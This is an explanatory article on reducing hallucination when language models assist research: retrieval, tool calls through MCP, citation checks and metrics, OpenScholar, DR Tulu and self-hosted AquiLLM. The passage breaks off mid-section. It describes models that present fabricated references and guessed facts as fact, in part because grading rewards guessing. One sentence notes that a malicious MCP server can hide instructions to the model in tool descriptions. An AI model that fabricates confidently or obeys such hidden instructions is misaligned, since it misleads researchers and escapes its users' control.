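# Connecting language models to open-source tools to reduce hallucination in research

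## Hallucination, and how a tool can prevent or catch it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing writing. Researchers use these models to search the literature, summarise papers, write analysis code and draft manuscripts, and the models do much of this well. They also produce false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell the two apart by style.

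These errors are usually called hallucinations. A hallucination is output presented as fact that is false or that the source the model relies on does not support. A common remedy is to connect the model to an outside resource, such as a collection of papers, a bibliographic database, a calculator or a proof checker. The aim is *grounding*, which means making the output depend on evidence outside the model's memory. Memory here means what training stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

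Researchers have often treated the two halves of that definition separately. *Factuality* is agreement with the world, while *faithfulness* is agreement with the documents or tool results the model received, whether or not those are right. An older division separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which the input neither supports nor contradicts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this division with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence about a "Parisian Tiger" that hunters wiped out in 1885 is extrinsic, because the animal never existed and the input contains nothing that would confirm or refute the claim.

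Some researchers would use the word hallucination only for answers that disagree with the evidence given to the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports their argument that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging faithfulness requires only the answer and the evidence. This definition makes tests easier to build, but it is too narrow for research, since an answer can agree with a retrieved paper and still be wrong because the paper is wrong.

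### Four errors in one answer

A researcher might ask a model by how much caffeine shortens reaction time after a night without sleep. The answer may cite a trial that nobody ran, with plausible authors, a real journal and a made-up title. This is a *fabricated reference*, a citation to a work or web address that does not exist. Such references have appeared in published papers.

A model may also cite a real trial as evidence about sleepless people when the trial's volunteers had slept normally. This is an *unsupported claim*, a statement whose cited source exists but does not support it. Unsupported claims are harder to spot than fabricated references because the link works and the title looks right, so someone has to open the paper to find the error.

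The model may also add a *wrong fact from memory*, with no source. For example, it may write that the body takes fifteen hours to clear half a dose of caffeine, when in healthy adults it takes around five. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) ranks contradictions of established knowledge, like this one, as the most common type of factual hallucination.

Finally, suppose the researcher supplies average reaction times of 310 milliseconds without caffeine and 279 with it, and the model reports an improvement of 15 per cent. The correct figure is 10 per cent, since 31 divided by 310 is 0.10. A worse error is to report the outcome of a statistical test that no program ran. A *wrong calculation* and an *invented result* have the same remedy, which is to run the computation.

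### Why models guess

The best-developed explanation of hallucination comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the cause lies in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Nothing in a person's name points to a birthday. Training text repeats Einstein's often enough for a model to learn it. If the text never gives the date and the model produces one anyway, it is picking among 365 candidates and will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose one uses the language model as a classifier, accepting a statement as valid whenever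 the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated at that threshold. For something like birthdays the last two terms are small. The reasoning behind the bound is that any falsehood the classifier accepts is one the model itself writes with at least the threshold probability. So a model that cannot separate true statements from false ones on some subject will also generate false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. For arbitrary facts the result simplifies: the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, one should expect wrong answers on at least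 a fifth of birthdays.

Language models have been notorious for getting references wrong, but the argument about one-off facts would predict few such errors, since a typical reference appears on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in its *Nature* version (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a neural network is poorly suited to recalling references and less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training text. If that is right, connecting a model to a bibliographic database should help more than training it on more references.

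Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only raise the score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. In an experiment in the 2026 paper, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 4,326 factual questions twice each, and the team withheld the answer whenever the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28 per cent of questions to 9. Accuracy also fell, from 71 per cent to 61, so an ordinary leaderboard would rank the model lower with this check than without it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing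 raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

The 2025 paper also describes a machine that never hallucinates and is easy to build. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and it returns "I don't know" to everything else, so it would be of little use for research. Connecting a language model to tools is an attempt to get that machine's reliability where the tools apply while keeping the model's range. The connection between the model and the tools is the weak point, because the model still writes the sentences and often decides whether to use a tool at all.

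### Before writing: retrieval

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means searching a document collection, then having the model answer from the passages found. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), software prepares the collection before anyone asks a question. It converts PDFs and web pages into clean text, keeps headings and dates as labels, and cuts the text into *chunks*, usually with a small overlap between neighbours. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) used chunks of 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) with an overlap of 25 for one of its datasets.

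Cutting a paper into chunks can separate a result from the context needed to interpret it. In a caffeine paper, the reaction times may fall into one chunk and the sentence explaining that the volunteers had slept normally into the chunk before. A search that returns only the numbers can then lead the model to make an unsupported claim. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested chunks of 80 to 140 tokens without overlap and recorded, for each size, whether the correct answer survived the cutting. Later stages could not recover an answer that was lost at this point.

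The software then indexes the chunks, and many systems build two indexes. A keyword index, commonly scored with the formula BM25, finds exact names and numbers. The other index uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a smaller model computes from passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a query arrives, the software computes its embedding q and compares it with each chunk's embedding d, often by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. This lets a question about "sleep deprivation" match a passage about "a night awake", even though the two phrases share no words.

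A *reranker*, a second model, may then reorder the best candidates. It reads the query and passage together, whereas the embedding model processes them separately. Published results differ on how much this helps. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that rerankers significantly raised the share of questions for which the right article was among the top chunks, to nearly all of them. *A Systems-Level Analysis* found little measurable effect, but its reranking step sorted passages by cosine similarity between embeddings, which is close to the signal that had already ranked them. The paper qualifies its finding for that reason. Since this was hardly a test of a full reranker, the two results conflict less than they seem to.

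The prompt, the text the model receives, comes last. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a simple template: an instruction to answer from the context that follows, then five retrieved chunks, then the question. In early experiments for *Continually self-improving AI*, placing the passages before the question worked significantly better than placing them after it.

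Retrieval most directly addresses wrong facts from memory, because the prompt now includes a passage giving the five-hour figure. It also makes fabricated references much less likely, provided the software restricts citations to documents the search returned. Otherwise, the model can still invent references from memory. Unsupported claims become rarer but still occur, since a model can misread a passage or overstate what it says. Kalai and colleagues warn that search may not help with miscalculation, and it probably won't unless a paper happens to contain the exact number. They add that grading still rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

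### During the work: tool calls

A *tool call* is a model's structured request to run a program, whose result goes back into the model's context, the text it works from. The surrounding software first gives the model a description of each available tool and its input format. For the caffeine question, one tool might be a Python interpreter. Instead of writing a percentage directly, the model writes a request containing the expression (310 − 279) / 310 × 100. The software, not the model, evaluates the expression and adds the result, 10, to the context. The model then makes another call or writes its answer. A model that repeatedly chooses tool calls and reads their results is an *agent*.

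The errors that the loop can prevent or catch depend on its tools. An interpreter handles calculation. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues link this failure to the model's processing tokens instead of letters, and one line of code gets the count right every time. A bibliographic lookup can expose a fabricated reference before it enters the text, and a query to a reference database can replace a constant the model recalled from memory. While the model is still writing, the most any tool can do about an unsupported claim is put the source into the context, as opening the cited trial does with the sentence about normal sleep.

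Even with this loop, a model may skip the interpreter and state a number anyway, or it may send the interpreter the wrong inputs. If it swaps the two averages, the interpreter will correctly compute (279 − 310) / 279 and return a change of −11 per cent. A reader who sees that code ran may trust that figure more than one from memory.

Connecting tools used to require separate code for every pairing of application and tool, so five applications and eight tools could need forty connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, removes most of that work. Each application implements the client side once and each tool implements the server side once, so the same example needs thirteen pieces of software. Two engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed MCP, and the company released it in November 2024, according to its *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025). On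 request, a server returns a list of its tools, with a plain-language description and input format for each. The application passes this list to the model, forwards any call the model makes to the server, and adds the reply to the model's context.

MCP is now the common way to connect models to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the development kits. The July 2026 version made the protocol's core stateless, meaning each request carries the information needed to process it, so a server does not have to keep a record of the session. This concerns how requests travel, but a server can still return an outdated record in the correct format, and a malicious one can hide instructions to the model inside a tool's description, where users do not see them.

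### After writing: verification

*Post-hoc verification* is checking an answer or its citations after the model has written them. Software can look up a reference's title, authors and year in a database, or request the page at a web address. These checks show only that the source exists. The trial with the well-rested volunteers passes them because it is a real trial. To catch that error, a person or another model must compare the statement with the source's text, and the other model can also make mistakes. Checking a suspect number means rerunning the computation. A fact from the model's memory comes without a source, so the checker must first find one.

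*A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system with such a check built in. The system combined keyword and embedding search, reranked the candidates and gave the model the top five chunks. A separate program then compared the saved answer with the saved chunks claim by claim, without searching again. This is a clean way to measure faithfulness, but any faithfulness check will pass a claim that agrees with a mistaken passage and fail a true claim whose evidence the search missed.

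The two-attempt procedure that Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro is also verification after writing, but it uses no outside evidence. It catches answers that vary between attempts but misses falsehoods that the model repeats consistently.

In principle, verification can catch all four errors, with a separate check for each. But a check only flags a claim, so the software, the model or the reader still has to delete it, correct it or find a better source.

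### Scoring citations

Developers need a way to count what such checks find. The measures now in common use come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support that have it, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. Liu and colleagues count almost every statement about the world as needing support, even obvious ones such as "the Pope is Catholic".

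Suppose the caffeine answer contains ten statements that need support, and eight citations. Six of the statements have a supporting citation, and six of the eight citations support their statement. Recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and precision is 6/8 = 0.75. A single score, F1, combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two, which makes it harder to score well by maximizing only one. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but almost no precision. An answer with ten statements and only one citation, which supported the statement it was attached to, would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of about 0.18.

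A separate rule covers sources that support only part of a sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source cited for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count towards precision. If one source had supported the whole sentence, a second that supported only half of it would not have counted.

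Liu and colleagues' audit of four commercial search engines in early 2023 found an average citation recall of 51.5 per cent and citation precision of 74.5 per cent, though these figures are now dated. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less precise citations (a correlation of −0.96). The team suspected that some systems copied their sources closely, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. An answer can therefore have a high citation score and still be poor. It can also be false, since a faithful report of a mistaken paper scores perfectly. The measures also treat a fabricated reference the same as a real paper on the wrong subject, because neither supports the claim, although most researchers would think the fabrication much worse.

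### What openness adds

In this field, "open" can describe software, models or data. *Open-source* software is code that anyone may inspect and reuse. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, though its training data and code may be closed. *Open data* is material that anyone may obtain and reuse, such as the full text of papers or bibliographic records. A system can combine open and closed parts. For example, a closed commercial model can search an open corpus through open-source code, and an open-weight model can query a proprietary database.

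The standard is higher for an AI system as a whole. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The Initiative asks developers for the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release data they cannot share, but publishing the parameters alone is not enough. Kalai and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3 open-source, but by this definition it is an open-weight model, because its developer published the parameters without the training data.

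Openness has practical benefits for a research group. The group can read the code and discover problems such as chunking that separates results from the description of the volunteers. It can run everything on its own machines, which matters for patient records and unpublished data. It can also keep the exact versions of the model, code and document collection to repeat an analysis years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a hosted model.

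Openness does not by itself make an answer more accurate. When Kalai and colleagues asked two closed systems, ChatGPT and Claude, and the open-weight DeepSeek what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, each made up a different expansion. Python would return the same quotient if its source code were closed. Closed tools can also provide some of the transparency that people credit to openness. The claim-by-claim checking system described above ran on commercial services from Amazon and Cohere, but its developers could still inspect each stage because they had saved its output. An open corpus can even make answers less complete, because it leaves out papers behind paywalls, and a model that answers only from the corpus will miss any evidence those papers contain.

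## OpenScholar: answering from 45 million open-access papers

OpenScholar is a system that answers questions about scientific literature from 45 million open-access papers and cites the passages it uses. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, led the work. Asai, He and colleagues first described the system in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the final version in February 2026. The team released the code, the trained models, the document collection with its index, the training data and the test questions. Other groups can therefore inspect or replace any part, for example by searching their own private documents instead of published papers.

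### From a question to a cited answer

The collection, peS2o, holds the text of open-access academic papers up to October 2024, but the team ran most of the tests on an earlier version that ends in January 2023. Software splits each paper into 250-word blocks and puts the paper's title in front of each one, which gives 234 million passages. A block that contains only results therefore still includes its paper's title, though often not the conditions of the experiment.

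The system searches three places for each question. The first is the collection, where an embedding model with 110 million parameters finds the 100 passages closest to the question. Asai and colleagues trained this model further on scientific text because general-purpose retrievers often do badly on specialised material. The second is Semantic Scholar, Ai2's free database of papers. Its programming interface doesn't work well with long questions, so a language model first turns the question into keywords, and the system takes the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. The third is You.com, a commercial web search, which the system restricts to academic sites such as PubMed. The system takes the full text of the top ten results where it is open, and the abstract otherwise.

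These searches can return over a thousand passages, far too many for the model that writes the answer, so a reranker with 340 million parameters scores each passage for relevance. To train it, the team had the language model Llama 3 70B write questions from abstracts and grade retrieved passages from 1 to 5. Passages graded 4 or 5 became examples of relevance, those graded 1 or 2 became examples of irrelevance, and the team discarded the 3s. The reranker therefore learned relevance from another language model's grades, which no human checked passage by passage. The system also allows at most three passages per paper and raises the scores of well-cited papers, which probably puts very recent work at a disadvantage. For questions that need several papers, the top ten passages go to the model that writes the answer.

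The writing model then drafts an answer with numbered citations, each pointing to one of those passages. Next it writes up to three comments on its own draft. Asai and colleagues give the example of a comment saying that the draft covers only one type of task and should include results from others. If a comment identifies missing content, the model also writes a new search query, and the system fetches more passages. The model revises the draft once for each comment.

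Finally, the model looks for statements that need a citation but lack one, and adds a citation where a passage supports the statement. It does not delete statements it finds no support for, so unsupported claims can remain in the final answer.

OpenScholar can use any capable language model to write its answers. Asai and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, and their own small model, OpenScholar-8B, with 8 billion parameters. To train OpenScholar-8B, they ran the whole pipeline with the 70B model on questions generated from 10,000 abstracts and used the best outputs as examples. During selection, the 70B model compared each first draft with its final revision. It chose the first draft about a fifth of the time, because repeated revision had over-edited the text or made it repetitive.

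### Why it cannot invent a paper

A language model working from memory has to generate the title of every paper it cites. In OpenScholar, the model writes only a number, and the software already has the matching passage and the title of its source paper. If the model writes a number that matches no passage, a program can detect the mistake by checking the number against a list, without interpreting any text.

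Asai and colleagues write the procedure as

y, **C** = G(x, R(x, **D**))

where x is the question, **D** the collection, R the search, G the writing model, y the answer and **C** its citations. Every citation in **C** must correspond to a passage that R returned. The added searches extend **D** beyond the stored collection, but the constraint is the same, and it holds however badly G writes.

To see how often models fabricate references without this constraint, the team asked three models to answer from memory and list the papers they used, then checked whether the titles existed.

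| System | Computer science: papers cited per answer | Fabricated | Biomedicine: papers cited per answer | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no retrieval | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |

The preprint's abstract gives a different range for GPT-4o, 78–90 per cent, which is the one most readers will have seen. It also appears in Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the press release for the final version. The counts support the table, since 4.97 of the 5.24 papers in GPT-4o's average biomedical answer, or 94.8 per cent, did not exist. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) quotes both the 78–90 range and a range of 78–98 per cent from the *Nature* paper. The second range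 matches the table if it covers all three models.

OpenScholar's score of zero invented references is mainly a result of its design, so a much worse model would score zero too. The score covers only the references that the software attaches. The model can still name a study from memory in the middle of a sentence, and deep research agents that write out web addresses themselves can invent them. The design also doesn't prevent unsupported claims, because the model can attach a real passage to a statement that the passage does not support.

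### How often the cited passages support the text

The team built ScholarQABench partly to measure that support. It has 2,967 questions written by experts, including 1,451 in biomedicine, 1,308 in neuroscience and 100 in computer science. The other 108 span computer science, biomedicine and physics and come with full answers by doctoral students and more senior scientists, who spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer. The benchmark also includes three older datasets whose questions can each be answered from a single paper.

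The two most important scores here are correctness and citation F1. For each of the 100 computer science questions, experts listed what a good answer should include, with an average of 4.4 items per question. A language model judges how many of these items an answer contains, which makes up 60 per cent of the correctness score. The other 40 per cent rewards suitable length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts. The correctness score therefore mostly measures coverage and presentation. A score of 51 does not mean that 51 per cent of the statements are true, and a false sentence about something not on the experts' list may lower the score very little.

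Citation F1 follows the precision and recall of Liu and colleagues, with a smaller language model deciding, sentence by sentence, whether the cited passage gives support. The preprint reports these results:

| System | Correctness, computer science | Citation F1, computer science | Citation F1, mixed fields | Citation F1, biomedicine | Citation F1, neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
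| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

OpenScholar-8B fabricated no papers and scored 47.9 for citations in computer science. GPT-4o with plain retrieval, which drew on passages from the same collection, scored 31.1. Even when all of a system's references are real, they often fail to support its claims, and how often varies a good deal between systems.

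PaperQA2 is a literature-review agent that uses GPT-4o to rerank passages, summarise them and write the answer. Nature Asia reports that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o in correctness by 6.1 per cent and PaperQA2 by 5.5. The preprint's abstract gave these margins as 5 and 7. Nature Asia's figures match the differences in the preprint's table (51.1 − 45.0 and 51.1 − 45.6), so they are not new results, and they are percentage points, not per cent.

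The GPT-4o in the first comparison had no access to papers. Once it could search the same collection, it scored 52.4, slightly more than OpenScholar-8B, so most of the gain in content seems to come from having papers to search. PaperQA2 had the better citation F1 in three of the four sets, though by only a tenth of a point in computer science. Its answers were short, averaging 167 words and about three citations on the mixed-field questions, which left less room for error but also covered less. The comparison may also be unfair to PaperQA2, because it comes without a collection of papers. The team supplied PDFs that OpenScholar's own search and Semantic Scholar had suggested, and left out papers behind paywalls.

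OpenScholar's F1 of 47.9 probably understates how well its citations support its statements. Asai and colleagues ran the same automatic check on the 108 answers written by experts, who scored 44.4 for precision and 41.5 for recall. OpenScholar-8B scored 42.5 and 43.2 on the same questions, which is the basis for the claim that its citation accuracy is on a par with that of human experts. The experts may have cited carelessly, but the team suggests that their scores are low because the check treats each sentence separately, and writers often leave a sentence uncited when the one beside it has the relevant source. This probably lowers everyone's scores, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many claims are unsupported.

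### Which parts do the work

Asai and colleagues also reran the computer science questions with one component removed at a time. Each cell lists correctness, then citation F1.

| Component removed | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 / 47.9 | 57.7 / 39.5 |
| Reranking | 49.6 / 28.2 | 52.4 / 22.9 |
| Self-feedback | 51.1 / 50.2 | 55.1 / 31.0 |
| Final citation check | 49.3 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 30.6 |
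| Special training of the 8B model | 49.4 / 42.3 | – |

Reranking matters most by a wide margin. Without it, the small model loses almost 20 points of citation F1 but less than 2 points of correctness. A plausible explanation is that a model given poor passages still writes much the same answer, partly from memory, and then cites whichever passage looks closest. Earlier tests gave mixed results on whether reranking is worthwhile, but here a full reranker had a large effect on citations.

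Removing self-feedback lowers GPT-4o's citation F1 by 8.5 points but raises the 8B model's by 2.3. With only 100 questions, the 2.3-point gain may be noise, but the smaller model does not get worse. Its training data included answers already revised through the feedback loop, because the team wanted it to learn to write the improved version directly. If it did, asking it to revise again adds time and expense for little benefit. A group running the 8B model on its own machines could reasonably turn off self-feedback and keep the reranker.

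The final citation check improves the small model's score by 3.9 points and GPT-4o's by 8.9, even though it only adds citations. Nobody tested a version that deletes statements that are still unsupported after the check, which would presumably score higher for citations but cover less.

Adding more passages can also make answers worse. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B improved in correctness when it received ten passages instead of five, but declined with more than ten. Its citation F1 fell as low as 10 with longer inputs, even though the model was designed to accept far longer ones. The specially trained version kept its citation F1 at around 40 with up to 20 passages.

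### What the experts preferred

Sixteen scientists compared system answers side by side with expert-written answers to the 108 mixed-field questions. No one judged answers to their own questions. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o in 70 per cent of comparisons and the human answer in 23 per cent, and the rest were ties. They preferred OpenScholar-8B in 51 per cent of its comparisons and the human answer in 37 per cent. For GPT-4o without retrieval, the figures were 32 and 54 per cent. The win rates for the two OpenScholar versions are the same in the *Nature* paper.

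These preferences are decent evidence that the answers are useful, but not much evidence that they are accurate. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, and an answer from OpenScholar-8B had about 22 citations, so they cannot have opened many of the cited papers. The team sorted 59 of the experts' written explanations by the reasons given. Coverage came up in 29 per cent, relevance in 23, organisation in 12 and citations in 9. Factual accuracy was not among the categories. Asai and colleagues warn that the experts may have focused more on overall quality than on whether the facts and citations were right.

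In one comparison, the question was how to cool the motion of tiny particles held in place by light. The expert chose OpenScholar's answer because it was more detailed, but complained that it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques and that some of its sources were not representative of the field. Across the whole set, experts liked OpenScholar with GPT-4o better than the 8B model, but its citations were weaker, with scores of 38.0 for precision and 37.1 for recall, both several points below the 8B model's. Liu and colleagues had found the same tension between usefulness and citation precision in commercial search engines.

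The length of OpenScholar's answers may help explain why experts preferred them. The preprint gives averages of 716 words for the GPT-4o version, 579 for the 8B model and 290 for the experts. In the *Nature* paper, according to Times Higher Education, the two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, against 424 for the human answers. To test the effect of length, the team had GPT-4o shorten its answers to 50 questions to about 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answers or called a tie 75 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the originals, so length by itself explains little of the preference. The shortened answers still drew on more papers, though, and the judges had mentioned breadth most.

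### An old baseline and newer systems

These tests used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was long out of date by the time *Nature* published the paper. Turner (2026) makes this his main criticism in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, reports that in his own use newer models invent far fewer references, especially with extended thinking switched on. His evidence is anecdotal, but it is reason enough not to quote 78.7 or 94.8 per cent as the rate for a current model, especially one that can search the web. In May 2026 he thought it was still an open question whether a specialised system would keep its lead over newer general ones.

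According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar was the basis for ScholarQA, which became the report-writing feature of Asta, Ai2's research assistant. The computer science questions in ScholarQABench were developed into ScholarQA-CS2, which uses real-world queries and calls for longer reports. Ai2 also opened the full-text passage index to other programs through Semantic Scholar's interface, so an agent can now search it without OpenScholar's writing model.

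ScholarQA-CS2 is part of *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a larger suite used to test 57 agents on more than 2,400 research problems. The suite supplies standard search tools over MCP and can hide papers published after a given date. Agents that use these tools search the same literature, so none can score higher by having a better library. Some commercial products used their own search, so this control does not apply to them. On ScholarQA-CS2, Ai2's Asta Scholar QA and two commercial tools, Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review, scored highest, at about 85 per cent or more. Their lead came from the citation part of the score. Over the whole suite, which includes coding, data analysis and complete research projects, the best agent scored only 53 per cent.

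In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Ai2's other successor to OpenScholar, an 8-billion-parameter agent that decides when to search papers, search the web or open a page. Unlike OpenScholar, which follows a fixed sequence, DR Tulu-8B can choose its next query based on the results of the last one. The 2026 conference version of the paper compares it with several newer general models on ScholarQA-CS2. Ai2 ScholarQA, in the first row, is the fixed pipeline that was developed from OpenScholar.

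| System | Content score | Citation precision | Citation recall | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | $1.30 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 | $0.002 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 91.5 | 77.4 | 43.1 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5 with search | 92.3 | 67.8 | 45.6 | $0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 83.1 | 68.5 | 29.4 | $0.13 |

GPT-5 and OpenAI's agent have caught up with the specialised systems on content but not on citations. The gap is widest in recall. More than half of GPT-5's statements that needed support did not have it. Even in DR Tulu's answers, roughly one citation in ten failed to support its statement. These numbers cannot be compared with OpenScholar's 47.9 because the questions, the judge and the scoring have all changed.

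There are reasons to discount the gap somewhat. Ai2 contributed to the benchmark and to both leading systems. The commercial systems cite web addresses instead of passages, so the evaluators had to download each page and judge its text. If a page blocked the download, a sound citation could be marked down. The test also did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, two of the models on Turner's list. A lead of 26 points or more in recall seems too large for these problems to explain fully, but a test by an outside group would be useful.

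DR Tulu's training also shows what happens to the guarantee against fabrication when an agent handles its own citations. The model writes the identifier of each passage it cites, and it could write one that no search returned. During training, Shao and colleagues therefore gave it a citation reward:

reward = 0.6 × (average citation F1 per claim) + 0.4 × (share of cited identifiers that match a returned passage)

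The second term discourages invented identifiers but doesn't rule them out. To restore OpenScholar's guarantee, the surrounding software has to reject any identifier that isn't on its list, which is easy to do. The first term deals with support, which a language model has to judge because there is no such list to check against.

Reinforcement learning, the stage that used this reward, raised citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6. It is less clear how much of that gain came from the citation reward. The model's main reward came from checklists of what a good answer to each question should contain, which another language model kept updating. When the team switched off the citation reward partway through a trial run, the overall score on ScholarQA-CS2 hardly changed (86.7 without it, 86.4 with it). They also switched it off in the main run, but later restored it because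 citation performance had dropped. The updated checklists could also penalise faults such as copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision without improving the answer.

Shao and colleagues then tried DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, using answers agreed on by medical experts. The systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the experts' facts, but DR Tulu was competitive with them on how well its sources supported its claims. The support check was lenient in one respect, because when only a source's title was available, the judge had to accept the source if the title looked relevant.

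## AquiLLM: a self-hosted assistant for one research group

OpenScholar searches papers that anyone can read, but much of what a research group knows is in draft papers, emails, meeting notes and instructions for new members. *AquiLLM* (Campbell, Boscoe and Do, 2025) introduced an open-source RAG system for this material, because most existing systems dealt with public documents and overlooked privacy. In 2026, five astronomers tested AquiLLM on 31 documents their group uses. It was fairly reliable at looking up facts and much weaker at comparing results.

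### Why a group would run its own model

The provider of a hosted model receives every question, along with every passage the software retrieves to answer it. *AquiLLM* (Stark, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of the system, reports that researchers often worry that a provider will keep this data or train on it. Some groups also have restricted data that they are not allowed to send out at all.

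Self-hosting usually means using a weaker model. A graphics processor has to hold the model's parameters and a working record of the text, and that record grows with the length of the text and the number of users. When memory runs out, the group must shorten the text, serve fewer people at once or move part of the record to slower memory. Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, who ran the test with the astronomers, found in *AquiLLM* (2026) that many larger models did not fit on their single Nvidia H100 processor or answered too slowly. They chose a 27-billion-parameter model and accept that the leading commercial models may do better.

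It is hard to say how much better a stronger model would do. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) notes that the best open-weight agent in AstaBench scored 11.1 per cent overall, against 53.0 for the best agent of any kind. That result dates from 2025 and includes coding and data analysis, so it probably exaggerates the gap for questions about a small set of papers. Boscoe and colleagues also connected commercial models to AquiLLM in informal tests and saw similar problems with grounding and synthesis, which suggests that a stronger model would not fix everything.

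Many groups can afford to rent a GPU. In September 2026, one H100 from a specialist cloud company cost about $1,440 to $2,520 a month, or $350 to $620 if rented only during office hours. Large cloud providers charged roughly three times as much.

"Self-hosted" needs some qualification. The astronomers' system ran on Jetstream2, an academic cloud at Indiana University, where the team controlled the system but did not own the machine. AquiLLM also allows calls to hosted models by default. Stark and colleagues warn that a group wanting to keep everything local must turn these calls off and configure each component for local use. In the astronomers' test, the system had no access to the public internet.

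### How AquiLLM finds and cites a passage

The 31 documents were 15 journal articles, 4 conference papers and 12 other items such as preprints, survey documentation and dataset descriptions. They included some of the group's unpublished work. AquiLLM cuts each document into chunks of 2,048 characters, roughly 300 words, with an overlap of 384 characters.

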